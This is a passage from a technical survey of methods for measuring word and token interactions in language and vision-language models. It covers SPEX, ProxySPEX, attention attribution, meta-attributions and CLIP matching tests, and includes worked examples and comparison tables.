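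That is why Archipelago first needs a detector. For each pair of words, the detector calculates the second difference twice, once with all the other words present and once with all of them absent, and averages the squares. Squaring keeps opposite signs from cancelling out, so the detector finds the interactions in the majority example. Archipelago then merges interacting pairs that share a word into larger groups. If the groups include every interaction and don't overlap, their island scores add up to the change in output.

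For 100 words, the detector needs 10,102 runs of the model: one with the complete text, one with every word masked, 200 with only one word masked or only one kept, and 9,900 with only two masked or only two kept. It assumes that no large interaction depends on a mixture of real and masked words, so it would miss a pair that interacts only when about half of the other words are present. Second differences in a neural network are also rarely exactly zero, so someone has to choose a cut-off. If the cut-off is too low, the merging can join the whole text into a single group.

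Integrated Hessians uses derivatives instead of masks. It applies integrated gradients to a word's integrated-gradients score, to find out how much of that score is due to another input. For an input $x$ and a baseline $x'$, the result for two different inputs is

$$\Gamma_{ij}=(x_i-x_i')(x_j-x_j')\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1\alpha\beta\,\frac{\partial^2f\big(x'+\alpha\beta(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\,d\alpha\,d\beta$$

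The Integrated Hessians scores add up to the change in output if they include each input's score with itself. But those self-scores can include part of the interaction between different inputs. For the product $x_1x_2$, changing the inputs from (0, 0) to (1, 1) raises the output by 1, though changing either input alone has no effect. Integrated Hessians gives the pair only 0.5 (0.25 in each order) and gives each input 0.25 with itself.

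The method also needs a useful second derivative, which rules out networks built from ReLU. The function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$ returns 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 when either is 0, so its second difference is 1. But its mixed second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kink, where it doesn't exist. Replacing ReLU with a smooth curve makes the formula usable, but the results then describe a slightly different model.

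### The cost of testing every group

All of these methods need much more computation as texts get longer. A text of 100 words has 4,950 pairs, 161,700 groups of three and about 75 million groups of five. Testing each one separately also produces false positives, a problem that Tsang, Enouen and Liu (2021) describe in *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction*. If no pair interacted and each test had a 5% false-positive rate, about 250 of the 4,950 pairs would still appear to interact.

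Dhamdhere and colleagues therefore used integrated gradients to choose a few influential words and calculated interactions only among those. This greatly reduces computation, but it can exclude words that matter. For example, "bad" has a Shapley value of only −0.05 in "not bad", so choosing words by that score would probably drop it.

### How SPEX finds the large interactions

SPEX, from Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, avoids going through the groups one by one. It assumes that only a few interactions are large and that each involves only a few words. It uses the Fourier transform for functions of present and absent inputs:

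$$c_G=2^{-n}\sum_{A}\chi_G(A)\,f(A),\qquad f(A)=\sum_{G}\chi_G(A)\,c_G$$

Here $c_G$ is the coefficient for a group of words $G$, and $A$ is the set of words left in the text. The sign $\chi_G(A)$ is −1 if $A$ contains an odd number of words from $G$, and +1 otherwise.

For "not bad", the Fourier coefficients are −0.125 for the empty set, −0.275 for "not", 0.025 for "bad" and 0.375 for the pair. The pair's coefficient is its interaction, 1.5, divided by 4. Formulas can convert Fourier coefficients into Möbius, Shapley-Taylor or Faith-Shap scores. Each coefficient is an average of the outputs, each taken with a plus or minus sign, so noise doesn't grow as it does with the Möbius transform.

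SPEX estimates the large coefficients in three steps:

1. It runs the model on a structured set of masks, usually 256. The Fourier transform of these outputs distributes all $2^n$ coefficients among 256 bins and adds up those in the same bin. If few coefficients are large, many bins contain only one large one.
2. It repeats the runs after switching some words between present and masked. A coefficient changes sign if its group contains an odd number of the switched words. For "not" and "bad", switching either word changes the sign, while switching both or an unrelated word doesn't. The pattern of signs therefore identifies the group. An error-correcting code, of the kind used in digital communication, determines which words to switch and allows for some wrong signs.
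3. It subtracts each coefficient it has found from the other bins that contain it, which can leave another large coefficient alone in its bin. It then repeats the search.

The number of runs is roughly $C\,2^b\,t\log n$. Kang and colleagues use three sets of masks ($C=3$), 256 bins per set ($b=8$) and $t=5$, which roughly limits interactions to five words. This requires 31,488 runs for 100 words and 43,008 for 1,000, so the number of runs grows slowly with length but is large even for 100 words.

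They tested how well the estimated function predicted the model's output for 10,000 random masks per text. Their measure, which they call faithfulness, is

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum(\hat f-f)^2}{\sum(f-\bar f)^2}$$

where $\hat f$ is the prediction and $\bar f$ the average output. A value of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means no improvement over always predicting the average. The models were a DistilBERT classifier for film reviews and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for two question-answering datasets, DROP and HotpotQA. The table compares SPEX with LIME, which has no interactions, and with Faith-Banzhaf up to pairs.

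| Input | Runs of the model per text | SPEX | LIME | Faith-Banzhaf |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reviews, 32–63 words | 21,504–27,648 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Reviews, 256–511 words | 35,328–39,168 | 0.76 | 0.62 | – |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | about 43,000 | 0.71 | 0.59 | – |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 21,504–27,648 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| DROP, 256–511 words | 35,328–39,168 | 0.48 | 0.43 | – |
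| HotpotQA, 32–63 sentences | 21,504–27,648 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 27,648–31,488 | 0.63 | 0.53 | – |

On short inputs, checking all pairs works almost as well as SPEX. The advantage of SPEX is that it still runs on long inputs, where Faith-Banzhaf needed too much computation (shown by dashes). But SPEX's lead over LIME varies a lot and is small on the longer DROP passages. Kang and colleagues also report an $R^2$ of 1.00 for reviews of 8 to 15 words, which means little because a 14-word review has only 16,384 possible masks, fewer than the number of runs SPEX would use for it.

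The measure favours methods designed to predict the model's output on randomly masked text. Random masks remove about half of each text, and SHAP had an $R^2$ of −17.31 on the longest reviews because Shapley values aren't meant to predict the output when so many words are missing. A high $R^2$ mostly shows that a method predicts the model's behaviour on badly damaged inputs, and is weaker evidence that it predicts the effect of small changes to the original text.

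### How ProxySPEX reduces the number of runs

In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) found a second pattern that reduces the computation the search needs. When a group of words has a large coefficient, the smaller groups inside it usually do too. To measure this, they took the groups with the largest coefficients, removed one word at a time from each, and counted how often the smaller group was also among those with the largest coefficients.

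For example, suppose the four largest coefficients belong to the empty set, "not", "bad" and the pair "not" and "very". Removing "very" from the pair leaves "not", which is on the list, but removing "not" leaves "very", which isn't. The pair scores ½ and the other three score 1, so the average is 0.875. On 20 film reviews and 20 image captions, the average was consistently above 0.8. The coefficients were recovered by SPEX, so the averages don't include interactions that SPEX missed.

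ProxySPEX uses this pattern by running the model on randomly masked inputs and training gradient-boosted trees to predict its outputs. Gradient-boosted trees are small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the ones before it. A tree that splits on "not" and then on "bad" can represent each word's separate effect and their interaction. The method then calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly and keeps the largest. About 200 coefficients predicted the outputs almost as well as the full set.

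The tests used four datasets, with inputs of 256–512 words for film reviews and DROP, 64–128 sentences for HotpotQA, and 60–85 image patches and caption words for MS-COCO. For an input with $n$ such parts, the number of runs was $\alpha n\log_2 n$, with $\alpha$ between 2 and 8, or about 4,900 to 19,700 runs for a 300-word review. With the same number of runs, ProxySPEX had an $R^2$ about 15–25% higher on average than a linear model without interactions.

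On film reviews and captions, *ProxySPEX* needed about a tenth as many model runs as SPEX to reach the same $R^2$. It was only about three times faster on reviews and five times faster on captions, because fitting the trees also takes time. The paper's main text and appendix name different Llama models for the question-answering tests, which makes those results harder to reproduce.

The trees do poorly when large groups of inputs interact but the smaller groups within them don't. Butler and colleagues confirmed this with an artificial function made of ten random groups of five inputs. If $R^2$ is low on new masks, this may have happened, and the list of interactions shouldn't be used.

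### What the measurements find in language models

The clearest results involve negation. In "Her acting never fails to impress", SPEX finds a strong interaction between "never" and "fails", while methods that don't measure interactions give each word a positive score. Dhamdhere and colleagues also found negation in an older sentiment classifier, in the phrase "won't be disappointed". They found that "crisp" had a stronger effect next to the "A" that opened one review, although "A" had almost no effect alone. They picked these examples from a hundred texts, so the examples don't show how common such interactions are.

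Long texts seem to depend on few interactions. SPEX used an average of 82 coefficients for reviews of more than 1,000 words, compared with 209 for reviews of 16 to 31 words. Part of this decline may come from the method, because the number of bins stays the same and $R^2$ falls as texts get longer. SPEX could be missing many small interactions in long reviews.

A modified trolley problem is a more useful test. The trolley is heading away from five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever, and pulling it might cause physical strain. GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024, wrongly rejected the statement "You should not pull the lever" 92.1% of the time. SPEX found a negative interaction among the words "pulling", "lever" and both uses of "trolley". Kang and colleagues suggest that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle.

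In one puzzle given to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, SPEX gave negative scores to many words in the sentence about physical strain, although that sentence should make the right answer more obvious. SHAP gave positive scores to words around "pulling" and "lever". Removing the sentence raised the model's accuracy from 11.8% to 20.8%, which supports SPEX's result. This check covers only one puzzle, but it used the model's answers rather than a person's impression of the explanation.

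On HotpotQA, SPEX also recovered more of the sentences that people marked as necessary than Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf did. In one text of 128 sentences, the strongest three-sentence interaction it found was between exactly the three sentences that contained the answer. This agreement with people is evidence that the interactions are plausible, but it doesn't establish that the model used those sentences, since it could have reached the answer another way.

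The same methods can treat attention heads as the inputs. Butler and colleagues switched off random sets of heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and measured its accuracy on history questions. They studied three layers (96 heads) at a time and used 5,000 ablations. Interactions, particularly between heads in the same layer, accounted for much more of the variation in the last three layers than in the first three. Using ProxySPEX to choose which heads to remove also preserved accuracy better than using a linear model. The test set had only 111 questions, so small differences in accuracy aren't reliable. Still, the results are a reason not to judge late heads only by ablating them one at a time.

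### How the baseline changes the result

Every second difference uses the model's outputs for texts with missing words, so it depends on what replaces those words. Dhamdhere and colleagues set a word's vector to zero, while Kang and colleagues used a token for unknown words. As with other removal tests, both methods produce inputs that the model may not have learned to handle.

In the "not bad" example, the scores also depend on the model's output for a text with neither word. Suppose that output is 0.3, perhaps because most of the model's training reviews were positive. If the other outputs stay the same, the interaction rises from 1.5 to 1.8, the island score falls from 0.5 to 0.2, and the Shapley values become 0.4 for "not" and −0.2 for "bad".

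Replacing "bad" with "good" also changes what the interaction measures. The four texts are then "not bad", "not good", "bad" and "good", which are all natural English. If they score 0.5, −0.7, −0.8 and 0.8, the interaction is 0.5 + 0.7 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 2.8. This measures how "not" changes the difference between "bad" and "good", which may be closer to what someone means by negation.

The strongest interactions are therefore worth calculating with at least two baselines, one of them made of ordinary words. An interaction that changes sign between baselines doesn't support a general claim that the words strengthen or weaken each other, but if only its size changes, the sign may still be reliable.

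### How group size changes the result

The units that get scores also determine which interactions are visible. If "not bad" is one unit, it gets a single score of 0.5, and the interaction between its two words isn't measured. If a tokenizer splits "unwatchable" into three pieces, the pieces may interact strongly, even though a reader sees a single word. Scoring whole sentences makes long documents manageable but hides the interactions within each sentence. Values of $R^2$ for words and sentences are also not directly comparable, because masking a sentence removes more text than masking a word.

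The scores also depend on the largest group allowed in the explanation. In the example with three words and an extra 6, Shapley-Taylor gives each pair a score of 2 when it stops at pairs, but 0 when it also includes the group of three. Repeating the calculation with groups one word larger shows whether the pair scores include part of a larger interaction. On a long text, this is practical only for a few selected words.

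As a final check, one can write out the four versions of the text for each of the strongest pairs and run the model on them. This takes little compute, since ten pairs need at most 40 runs. Doing the same calculation for random pairs at similar distances in the text shows how large a second difference can be without selection. Repeating the check on a strong pair after changing a few other words in the sentence shows whether the two words interact only in that particular sentence.

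## Internal and external methods compared on interactions

Attention weights can differ completely from the interactions between tokens, as two very small models show. Some papers still read interactions directly from the weights, which give one number for every pair of tokens, instead of running the model on four versions of a text. *From Sparsity to Simplicity* (2026), for example, uses attention scores as its picture of "token interactions".

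### A large weight without an interaction

Suppose token 1 attends to token 2 with a weight of 0.9, and the model reads its output from token 1's position. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be 1 when a token is present and 0 when it is masked. The position keeps its own content and adds what the head copies. With the attention weights held fixed and a linear read-out, the output is

$$y=x_1+0.9\,x_2$$

The four outputs are 1.9 with both tokens, 1 with only token 1, 0.9 with only token 2 and 0 with neither. The interaction is 1.9 − 1 − 0.9 + 0 = 0. The interaction is also zero for any other weight, because the weight only sets the size of token 2's separate effect.

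In a real attention head, the weights change when a token is removed, and this can produce an interaction. Suppose a third position attends equally to itself, with value 0, and to tokens 1 and 2, each with value 3. The output is 2 with both tokens, 1.5 with only one and 0 with neither, so the interaction is −1. It arises because removing one token raises the other's weight from one third to one half. If the weights stay frozen at one third, the outputs are 2, 1, 1 and 0, and the interaction is zero. In both cases, how strongly tokens 1 and 2 attend to each other makes no difference.

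### An interaction without attention between the tokens

Now suppose tokens 1 and 2 never attend to each other in any head. A third position collects both, and a unit in the next feed-forward part computes

$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$$

The output is 1 with both tokens and 0 otherwise, so the interaction is 1. An attention map would show a link from the third position to each token but no link between the two tokens. The map would look the same if the unit computed $x_1+x_2$, which has no interaction.

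The gradient maps that *From Sparsity to Simplicity* uses for models without attention have a similar problem. They measure how sensitive one position's output is to another position's input, and in the first small model that sensitivity is 0.9 even though the interaction is zero. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) tried attention maps as a replacement for removing image patches because they need less computation, but advises treating them only as qualitative visualisations.

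### Attention attribution

A better internal method would at least take the output into account. Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Attention Attribution*, did this by applying integrated gradients to the attention links instead of the input. For head $h$ with the weight matrix $A_h$, the scores are

$$\mathrm{Attr}_h(A)=A_h\odot\int_0^1\frac{\partial F(\alpha A)}{\partial A_h}\,d\alpha$$

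where $F$ is the model's output as a function of the attention weights. The factor $\alpha$ scales the weights from zero, where no token attends to anything, up to their actual values. In practice, Hao and colleagues averaged the gradients at 20 points along the way. For a text of 128 tokens, this took about one second with BERT on a single graphics card.

In one example, BERT classified the relation between two sentences as a contradiction. Links to the separator token had large attention weights but little attribution. Most of the attribution went to links between "don't" in the first sentence and "I know" in the second.

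The scores also identified useful heads. On MNLI, a dataset of inferences between sentences, BERT kept about 60% accuracy with only the 10% of heads that scored highest, compared with about 40% when a simpler gradient measure chose the heads. Hao and colleagues then inserted the word patterns with the highest attribution into other texts. Adding one pattern to the premise reduced accuracy on entailment examples from 82.87% to 0.8%. The experiment doesn't separate the joint effect of a pattern's words from the effect of each word alone.

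Attention attribution measures how much the output depends on a link, and it isn't a measure of interaction either. In the first small model, the link with a weight of 0.9 gets an attribution of 0.9, although the interaction is zero. In the second, the output along the path is $\mathrm{ReLU}(2\alpha-1)$, so each link into the third position gets 0.5 and the pair of interacting tokens gets zero. Someone using attention attribution to look for interactions should therefore also look for strong links that meet at the same position.

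Another weakness is the starting point of the integration. *Timing-Aware and Interpretable Self-Attention for Event-Based Wearable Task Transition Detection* (2026) argues that attention attribution assumes a neutral starting state, although other heads and the existing hidden states remain active. In the first small model, the output is still 1 when the weight is set to zero, and the links can't account for this. Halfway along the path, a position's weights also sum to 0.5, whereas the softmax always produces weights that sum to 1.

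### The layer-wise version

Ye, Nair and Durrett (2021), in *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals*, changed the method for question answering. In their account of the original, the weights in all layers grow together from zero. But the weights in later layers depend on the hidden states from earlier ones, so forcing all of them at once can distort the gradients. Their layer-wise version scales the weights in one layer and lets the model compute the rest as usual:

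$$\mathrm{Attr}(A_i)=A_i\odot\int_0^1\frac{\partial F_{/i}(\alpha A_i)}{\partial A_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here $A_i$ holds the weights of all heads in layer $i$, and $F_{/i}$ is the model's output when only that layer's weights change. The score for a pair of tokens is the sum over all heads and layers.

Suppose information reaches the output through one link in layer 1 and another in layer 2, both with a weight of 1, and the output is the product of the two weights. Scaling both weights by $\alpha$ at once makes the output $\alpha^2$, and each link gets a score of 0.5. Scaling one layer at a time makes the output $\alpha$, and each link gets a score of 1, because cutting either one removes the whole effect. The layer-wise scores add up to 2, twice the output, so they are better read as the importance of each link than as shares of the prediction.

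Hao and colleagues illustrate their formula with a single layer, so they may not have scaled all layers together in their own experiments. The gap between the two versions below applies to Ye and colleagues' implementation of the original.

### Predicting how a model reacts to changed facts

Ye and colleagues tested whether explanations could predict a model's behaviour on realistic changes to a text. In their first example, a RoBERTa network from 2019, fine-tuned on HotpotQA, correctly answered "yes" when asked whether two films were both documentaries. Integrated gradients highlighted the word "documentary" in both films' descriptions, which suggests that the model compared them. But the answer stayed "yes" when "romance" replaced either or both instances of the word. The layer-wise method had assigned little importance to the two words and most of it to links with the question.

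The full study follows the same procedure. It states a hypothesis about the model, runs the model on changed texts to find out whether the hypothesis holds, and then tries to predict the result from the explanation of the original text alone. There were three sets of questions:

- Yes/no questions ask whether two things share a property, such as "Were Ulrich Walter and Léopold Eyharts both from Germany?" The hypothesis is that the model compares the properties. Swapping "French" and "German" in the two descriptions gives four versions of each text. If the answer changes in any of them, the hypothesis counts as true. The explanation predicts this when the property words have a high total score. This set has 50 questions and 200 texts.
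- Bridge questions need two facts. One asks for the fight song of the university whose main campus is in Lawrence, Kansas. The hypothesis is that the model uses the whole question. To test it, the researchers added sentences that answer only the main part, such as one about the fight song of the University of Texas. The explanation predicts that the model will be misled when the main part has a large share of the question's total score. This set has 50 questions and 150 texts.
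- The SQuAD set uses existing misleading sentences. The hypothesis is that the model resists all of them, and the explanation predicts this when names and numbers in the question have high scores. This set has 276 questions and 1,506 texts.

The table gives prediction accuracy in per cent, followed by the area under the ROC curve, where 50 is chance. DiffMask learns which tokens it can hide without changing the answer.

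| Method | Yes/no | Bridge | SQuAD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always the more common result | 52.0 / – | 56.0 / – | 52.1 / – |
| Model's confidence in its answer | 64.0 / 49.8 | 66.0 / 65.9 | 58.3 / 57.8 |
| LIME | 72.0 / 73.6 | 74.0 / 71.4 | 67.7 / 68.3 |
| SHAP | 72.0 / 70.5 | 76.0 / 75.0 | 65.9 / 68.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 72.0 / 75.2 | 72.0 / 77.9 | 61.6 / 61.1 |
| DiffMask | 66.0 / 60.2 | 68.0 / 62.3 | 57.6 / 53.6 |
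| Archipelago | 56.0 / 53.2 | 62.0 / 57.5 | 58.6 / 56.2 |
| Attention attribution | 66.0 / 63.6 | 72.0 / 79.1 | 69.4 / 72.5 |
| Layer-wise attention attribution | 84.0 / 87.9 | 78.0 / 81.7 | 70.0 / 72.1 |

On yes/no questions, the layer-wise method predicted 42 of 50 results correctly, compared with 36 for the best token methods. On bridge questions, it beat SHAP by only one question. On SQuAD, it did about as well as the original attention attribution and slightly better than LIME.

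The accuracies are also too high, because Ye and colleagues chose each method's threshold on the same questions they used for the test. For example, the model's confidence had an area of 49.8 on yes/no questions, which is no better than chance, yet the best threshold gave an accuracy of 64%. The area doesn't depend on a threshold, and by that measure the layer-wise method still leads integrated gradients by 12.7 points on yes/no questions. Its advantage there is probably real for this model, but 50 questions are too few to say how large it is.

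### What the 2021 study can't separate

The results of Ye and colleagues don't establish their conclusion that pairwise explanations suit reading comprehension better than token scores, because the two attention methods differ from LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients both in scoring pairs instead of tokens and in using the model's internal weights. The only external method with interactions was Archipelago, which scores a group of words by masking everything else. In question answering, that can leave a few words that make no sense, as Ye and colleagues point out, so Archipelago's poor result is weak evidence against external interaction methods in general.

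The way they used the pair scores causes a bigger problem. To predict the result for a yes/no question, they added up the scores of all pairs that contained a property word:

$$\text{factor}=\sum_{i\in P\ \text{or}\ j\in P}s_{ij}$$

where $P$ is the set of property words and $s_{ij}$ the score of a pair. This sum ignores which words are linked. A strong link between "French" and "German" counts the same as one between "French" and a comma. In effect, the study compared several ways of scoring groups of tokens, and the one based on attention links did best.

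A model can also pass the yes/no test without an interaction. Suppose the model answers "yes" whenever the first person is German and ignores the second person's nationality. Its answer changes in two of the four versions, so the study would record that it compares the properties, although the interaction is zero. The four versions provide the outputs needed to calculate a second difference, but the study checked only whether any answer changed.

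To separate the effects of format and source, a study would need to compare internal and external scores in both formats on the same texts, with measured second differences as the target. Even such a study would leave some behaviour unexplained. When Ye and colleagues changed only the order of the paragraphs, the model often gave a different answer, and none of the attribution methods could reveal this sensitivity to order.

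### Meta-attributions

A more recent method, from *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli, 2026), turns token scores into pair scores by measuring how much the presence of one input changes another input's score. This lets us compare the two formats while keeping the same source.

Let $a_i(S)$ be the score that some method gives input $i$ when only the inputs in $S$ are present. The meta-attribution of input $j$ to input $i$ is the average change in $i$'s score when $j$ joins the others, calculated with the Shapley rule:

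$$m_{j\to i}=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{a_i(S\cup\{i,j\})-a_i(S\cup\{i\})}{(n-1)\binom{n-2}{|S|}}$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ inputs, and input $i$ is always present. Its separate effect, $m_{i\to i}$, is its score when all other inputs are masked. The separate effect and the meta-attributions from all other inputs add up to $i$'s original score.

The paper's example is $f=x_1+x_1x_2^2$. With a baseline of zero, $x_1=1$ and $x_2=3$, the output is 10. Changing only $x_1$ from zero gives 1, and changing only $x_2$ gives 0, so the interaction is 10 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 9. Integrated gradients gives the inputs scores of

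$$1\cdot\int_0^1(1+9\alpha^2)\,d\alpha=4,\qquad 3\cdot\int_0^1 6\alpha^2\,d\alpha=6$$

Integrated Hessians applies integrated gradients again to each of these scores. The first score is $x_1+\tfrac13x_1x_2^2$, and the second application divides its value of 4 into 2 for $x_1$ and 2 for $x_2$. The second score is $\tfrac23x_1x_2^2$, and its value of 6 is divided into 2 for $x_1$ and 4 for $x_2$. Integrated Hessians therefore gives $x_2$ a separate effect of 4, although $x_2$ has no effect on its own. The pair receives only 4 of the 9 units of interaction, and the other 5 go to the separate effects because the method moves both inputs away from zero together.

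Meta-attributions avoid the leak by keeping the scored input at its actual value. When $x_2$ is zero, integrated gradients gives $x_1$ a score of 1. This is the separate effect of $x_1$, and the remaining 3 points of its score come from $x_2$. When $x_1$ is zero, $x_2$ scores 0, so its whole score of 6 comes from $x_1$.

| Method | Separate effect of $x_1$ | Separate effect of $x_2$ | $x_2$ on $x_1$'s score | $x_1$ on $x_2$'s score | Sum |
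| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Integrated Hessians | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Meta-attribution of integrated gradients | 1 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| Meta-attribution of Shapley values | 1 | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 10 |
| Meta-attribution of gradient × input | 1 | 0 | 9 | 18 | 28 |

All three meta-attributions find the correct separate effects, but, as the last row shows, gradient × input overstates the total, and its pair scores are wrong as a result. Integrated gradients gives 3 in one direction and 6 in the other because $x_2$ is squared, while Shapley values give 4.5 in both directions for the same function. The asymmetry comes from the scoring rule, so it isn't evidence that one input acts on the other inside the model.

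Meta-attributions can be purely external, as when they are computed from Shapley values. In that case, the two meta-attributions for a pair of inputs, one in each direction, add up to the pair's Shapley-Taylor score. When they are computed from attention or AttnLRP, the method is a hybrid that removes inputs, as external methods do, and measures how an internal score changes. A good result for the hybrid is therefore not evidence that internal signals alone capture interactions.

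### Matching words to images

The main test uses CLIP and similar models, which encode an image and a text separately and output how similar the two encodings are. The researchers combine four photographs into a grid, for example a fish, a koala, a balloon and a laptop, and pair it with the four words. A good explanation should give each word positive scores with its own photograph and negative scores with the others. The measure is the share of the total score that has the expected sign. Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*.

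In this test, meta-attributions measure how removing words changes a patch's relevance while the image stays intact. Suppose a patch of the koala has an attention-based relevance of 0.8 with the text "fish koala", 0.7 with only "koala", 0.2 with only "fish" and 0.1 with no words. Adding "koala" raises the relevance by 0.6 with or without "fish", so "koala" gets 0.6 for this patch, and "fish" gets 0.1 by the same calculation. Four words have only 16 subsets, so their meta-attributions can be calculated exactly.

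The 2026 comparison includes two other methods with pair scores. One is FIxLIP, an external method from the 2025 paper. It masks patches and words at random, then fits separate and pair scores to predict the similarity. The two encoders work independently, so 1,000 masked images and 1,000 masked texts give a million similarities from 2,000 encodings. Users can choose the probability that each token is kept, so masked inputs can stay closer to normal ones. *Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing* (2026) later applied FIxLIP to BiomedCLIP.

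exCLIP, from Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions*, uses gradients. It starts from the second difference between the whole image and the whole text, with a black image and padding tokens as baselines:

$$f(a,b)-f(r_a,b)-f(a,r_b)+f(r_a,r_b)$$

The output is a dot product of two independent encodings, so exCLIP can calculate the contributions to each encoding separately and then take their dot products. If a patch adds (2, 1) to the image encoding and a word adds (0.5, −0.3) to the text encoding, their pair score is 2 × 0.5 + 1 × (−0.3) = 0.7. Apart from numerical error, the scores of all pairs add up to the second difference. The scores depend only on how the output changes with the two inputs, so exCLIP also counts as external when it starts from the actual inputs. The derivation doesn't work for models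 whose encoders exchange information.

Baniecki and colleagues ran the test in 2026 with ten object classes from ImageNet. The results with four objects were:

| Method | CLIP (ViT-B/16) | MetaCLIP-2 (ViT-H/14) | SigLIP-2 (ViT-L/16) | SigLIP-2 (ViT-B/32) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Meta-attention | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Meta-Grad-ECLIP | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
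| FIxLIP | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| exCLIP | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.46 |

Grad-ECLIP is a gradient-based heatmap for such models, and Meta-Grad-ECLIP is its meta-attribution.

Most of CLIP's rise from 0.25 to 0.90 follows from the format of the heatmaps. If the same heatmap has to serve for all four words and contains no negative values, each part of the image is right for one word and wrong for three, so the result is 0.25 however well the heatmap finds the objects. With one, two and three words, the highest possible results are 1, 0.5 and 0.33, and CLIP's attention got 0.77, 0.46 and 0.32. The attention map was finding the named objects quite well, but it could not show which word belonged to which object.

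External token scores have the same difficulty. In the 2025 test on a version of CLIP with larger patches, ordinary Shapley values scored 0.37 with four objects, while FIxLIP with Shapley interactions scored 0.86. Switching from token scores to interaction scores made a much larger difference than choosing between internal and external scores.

The ranking of methods that score pairs depends on the model. Meta-attention leads FIxLIP by 0.11 on CLIP, but FIxLIP leads by 0.06 on the smaller SigLIP-2 model (ViT-B/32). On MetaCLIP-2, meta-attention and exCLIP tie with four objects, and meta-attention leads by only 0.02 with one, two or three. exCLIP does badly on both SigLIP-2 models. The choice of mask matters less, since replacing words or hiding them from attention instead of deleting them changed the meta-attribution results by at most 0.05.

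A high score in this test also doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful, because the expected answer comes from the photographs' labels. If a model really confused the lemon with the balloon, a faithful explanation would lose points for showing it. Baniecki and colleagues found in 2025 that exCLIP matched words to photographs better than FIxLIP, scoring 0.92 against 0.81 to 0.86, but did poorly when they inserted and deleted tokens according to its scores. They think this is because exCLIP omits separate effects, as well as interactions within the image or within the text. The 2026 paper doesn't report an insertion and deletion test for meta-attributions, so it doesn't show whether they have a similar weakness.

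### Language models

There is much less evidence for language. Baniecki and colleagues applied meta-attributions of AttnLRP to eight Gemma 3 models, using 21 prompts in which people had marked word pairs in advance. One prompt asks whether a recipe is suitable for a vegan guest and mentions "honey butter". AttnLRP ranked "recipe", "vegan" and "butter" highest, while the meta-attributions highlighted the pairs "is" with "vegan" and "honey" with "butter". Overall, the meta-attributions recovered the marked pairs more often than AttnLRP did.

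AttnLRP had a disadvantage in this comparison. To turn its token scores into pair scores, the researchers added the two scores and took the absolute value. Two words with scores of 5 and −5 therefore get zero as a pair, even if both matter. The researchers chose this method deliberately, because they expect token scores to fail when scores cancel like this. They describe the language results as a qualitative showcase of a few prompts and say that a proper comparison would need tests of faithfulness. Agreement with marked pairs measures plausibility. The test also includes no external interaction method.

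Other direct comparisons are hard to find. The experiments on SPEX and ProxySPEX compared them with other external methods, and the experiments on QK attribution tested interventions on heads. There is still no good evidence on whether internal or external scores are better at finding interactions in current language models.

### Which method to use

The second difference measures, by definition, whether two words act jointly on the output, and no internal score can replace it. If there are only a few suspected pairs and the words have natural replacements, calculating it takes four runs per pair. If no pairs are suspected and the text is long, ProxySPEX can search for interactions when several thousand runs are feasible.

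When the weights are accessible, layer-wise attention attribution can produce a shortlist of word pairs with much less computation. The shortlist should include pairs with strong links into the same position as well as pairs with a strong link between them. Each pair still needs the four-version check, because a strong link may carry a word's separate effect rather than an interaction.

The internal methods are more useful for finding out how the model combined two words. Attention attribution shows which links the output depended on, and QK attribution can explain why a particular head formed one of those links. Even a precise measurement of the second difference doesn't provide either answer.

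Meta-attention is a reasonable first choice for finding which word matches which part of an image in CLIP, as is Meta-Grad-ECLIP in SigLIP-2. FIxLIP is the better choice when the scores must predict the effect of removing several words or patches, because it fits them to such removals.

The simplest way to test whether a model's prediction would stay the same if the facts changed, as in the study of yes/no questions, is to change the facts and run the model again. Forecasting the result from an explanation is worthwhile only when there are too many possible changes to try, and researchers should then run the model on a sample of those changes to measure how often the forecasts are right.

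## Choosing an interactive tool

Changing one word and running a model again takes a few lines of code. An interactive tool is worth setting up when this has to be done many times, or when the question concerns attention heads or learned features, which are hard to read as raw numbers. The right tool depends on the task. A display of attention weights can suggest that a head links "not" to "dull", but testing whether that link affects the label requires a tool that can change the input or the model's internal signals.

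### Browsing attention heads

*A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (Vig, 2019) presents BertViz, a tool that displays attention in BERT and GPT-2 for one text at a time. Its model view shows a small picture of every head (24 × 16 = 384 for BERT-Large), and clicking a picture enlarges it. The head view draws lines from each token to the tokens it attends to, with thicker lines for larger weights. For sentence pairs, a filter shows only the attention from one sentence to the other, which helps users find heads that compare the two.

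A third view breaks an attention score into the products of matching query and key entries. Vig used it on a GPT-2 head whose attention fades with distance. The queries were nearly the same for every token except the first, so the content of the text hardly mattered, and the products at a few positions in the vectors shrank with distance. Researchers could change the entries at those positions to see whether the attention still fades, but the 2019 version of the tool didn't allow this.

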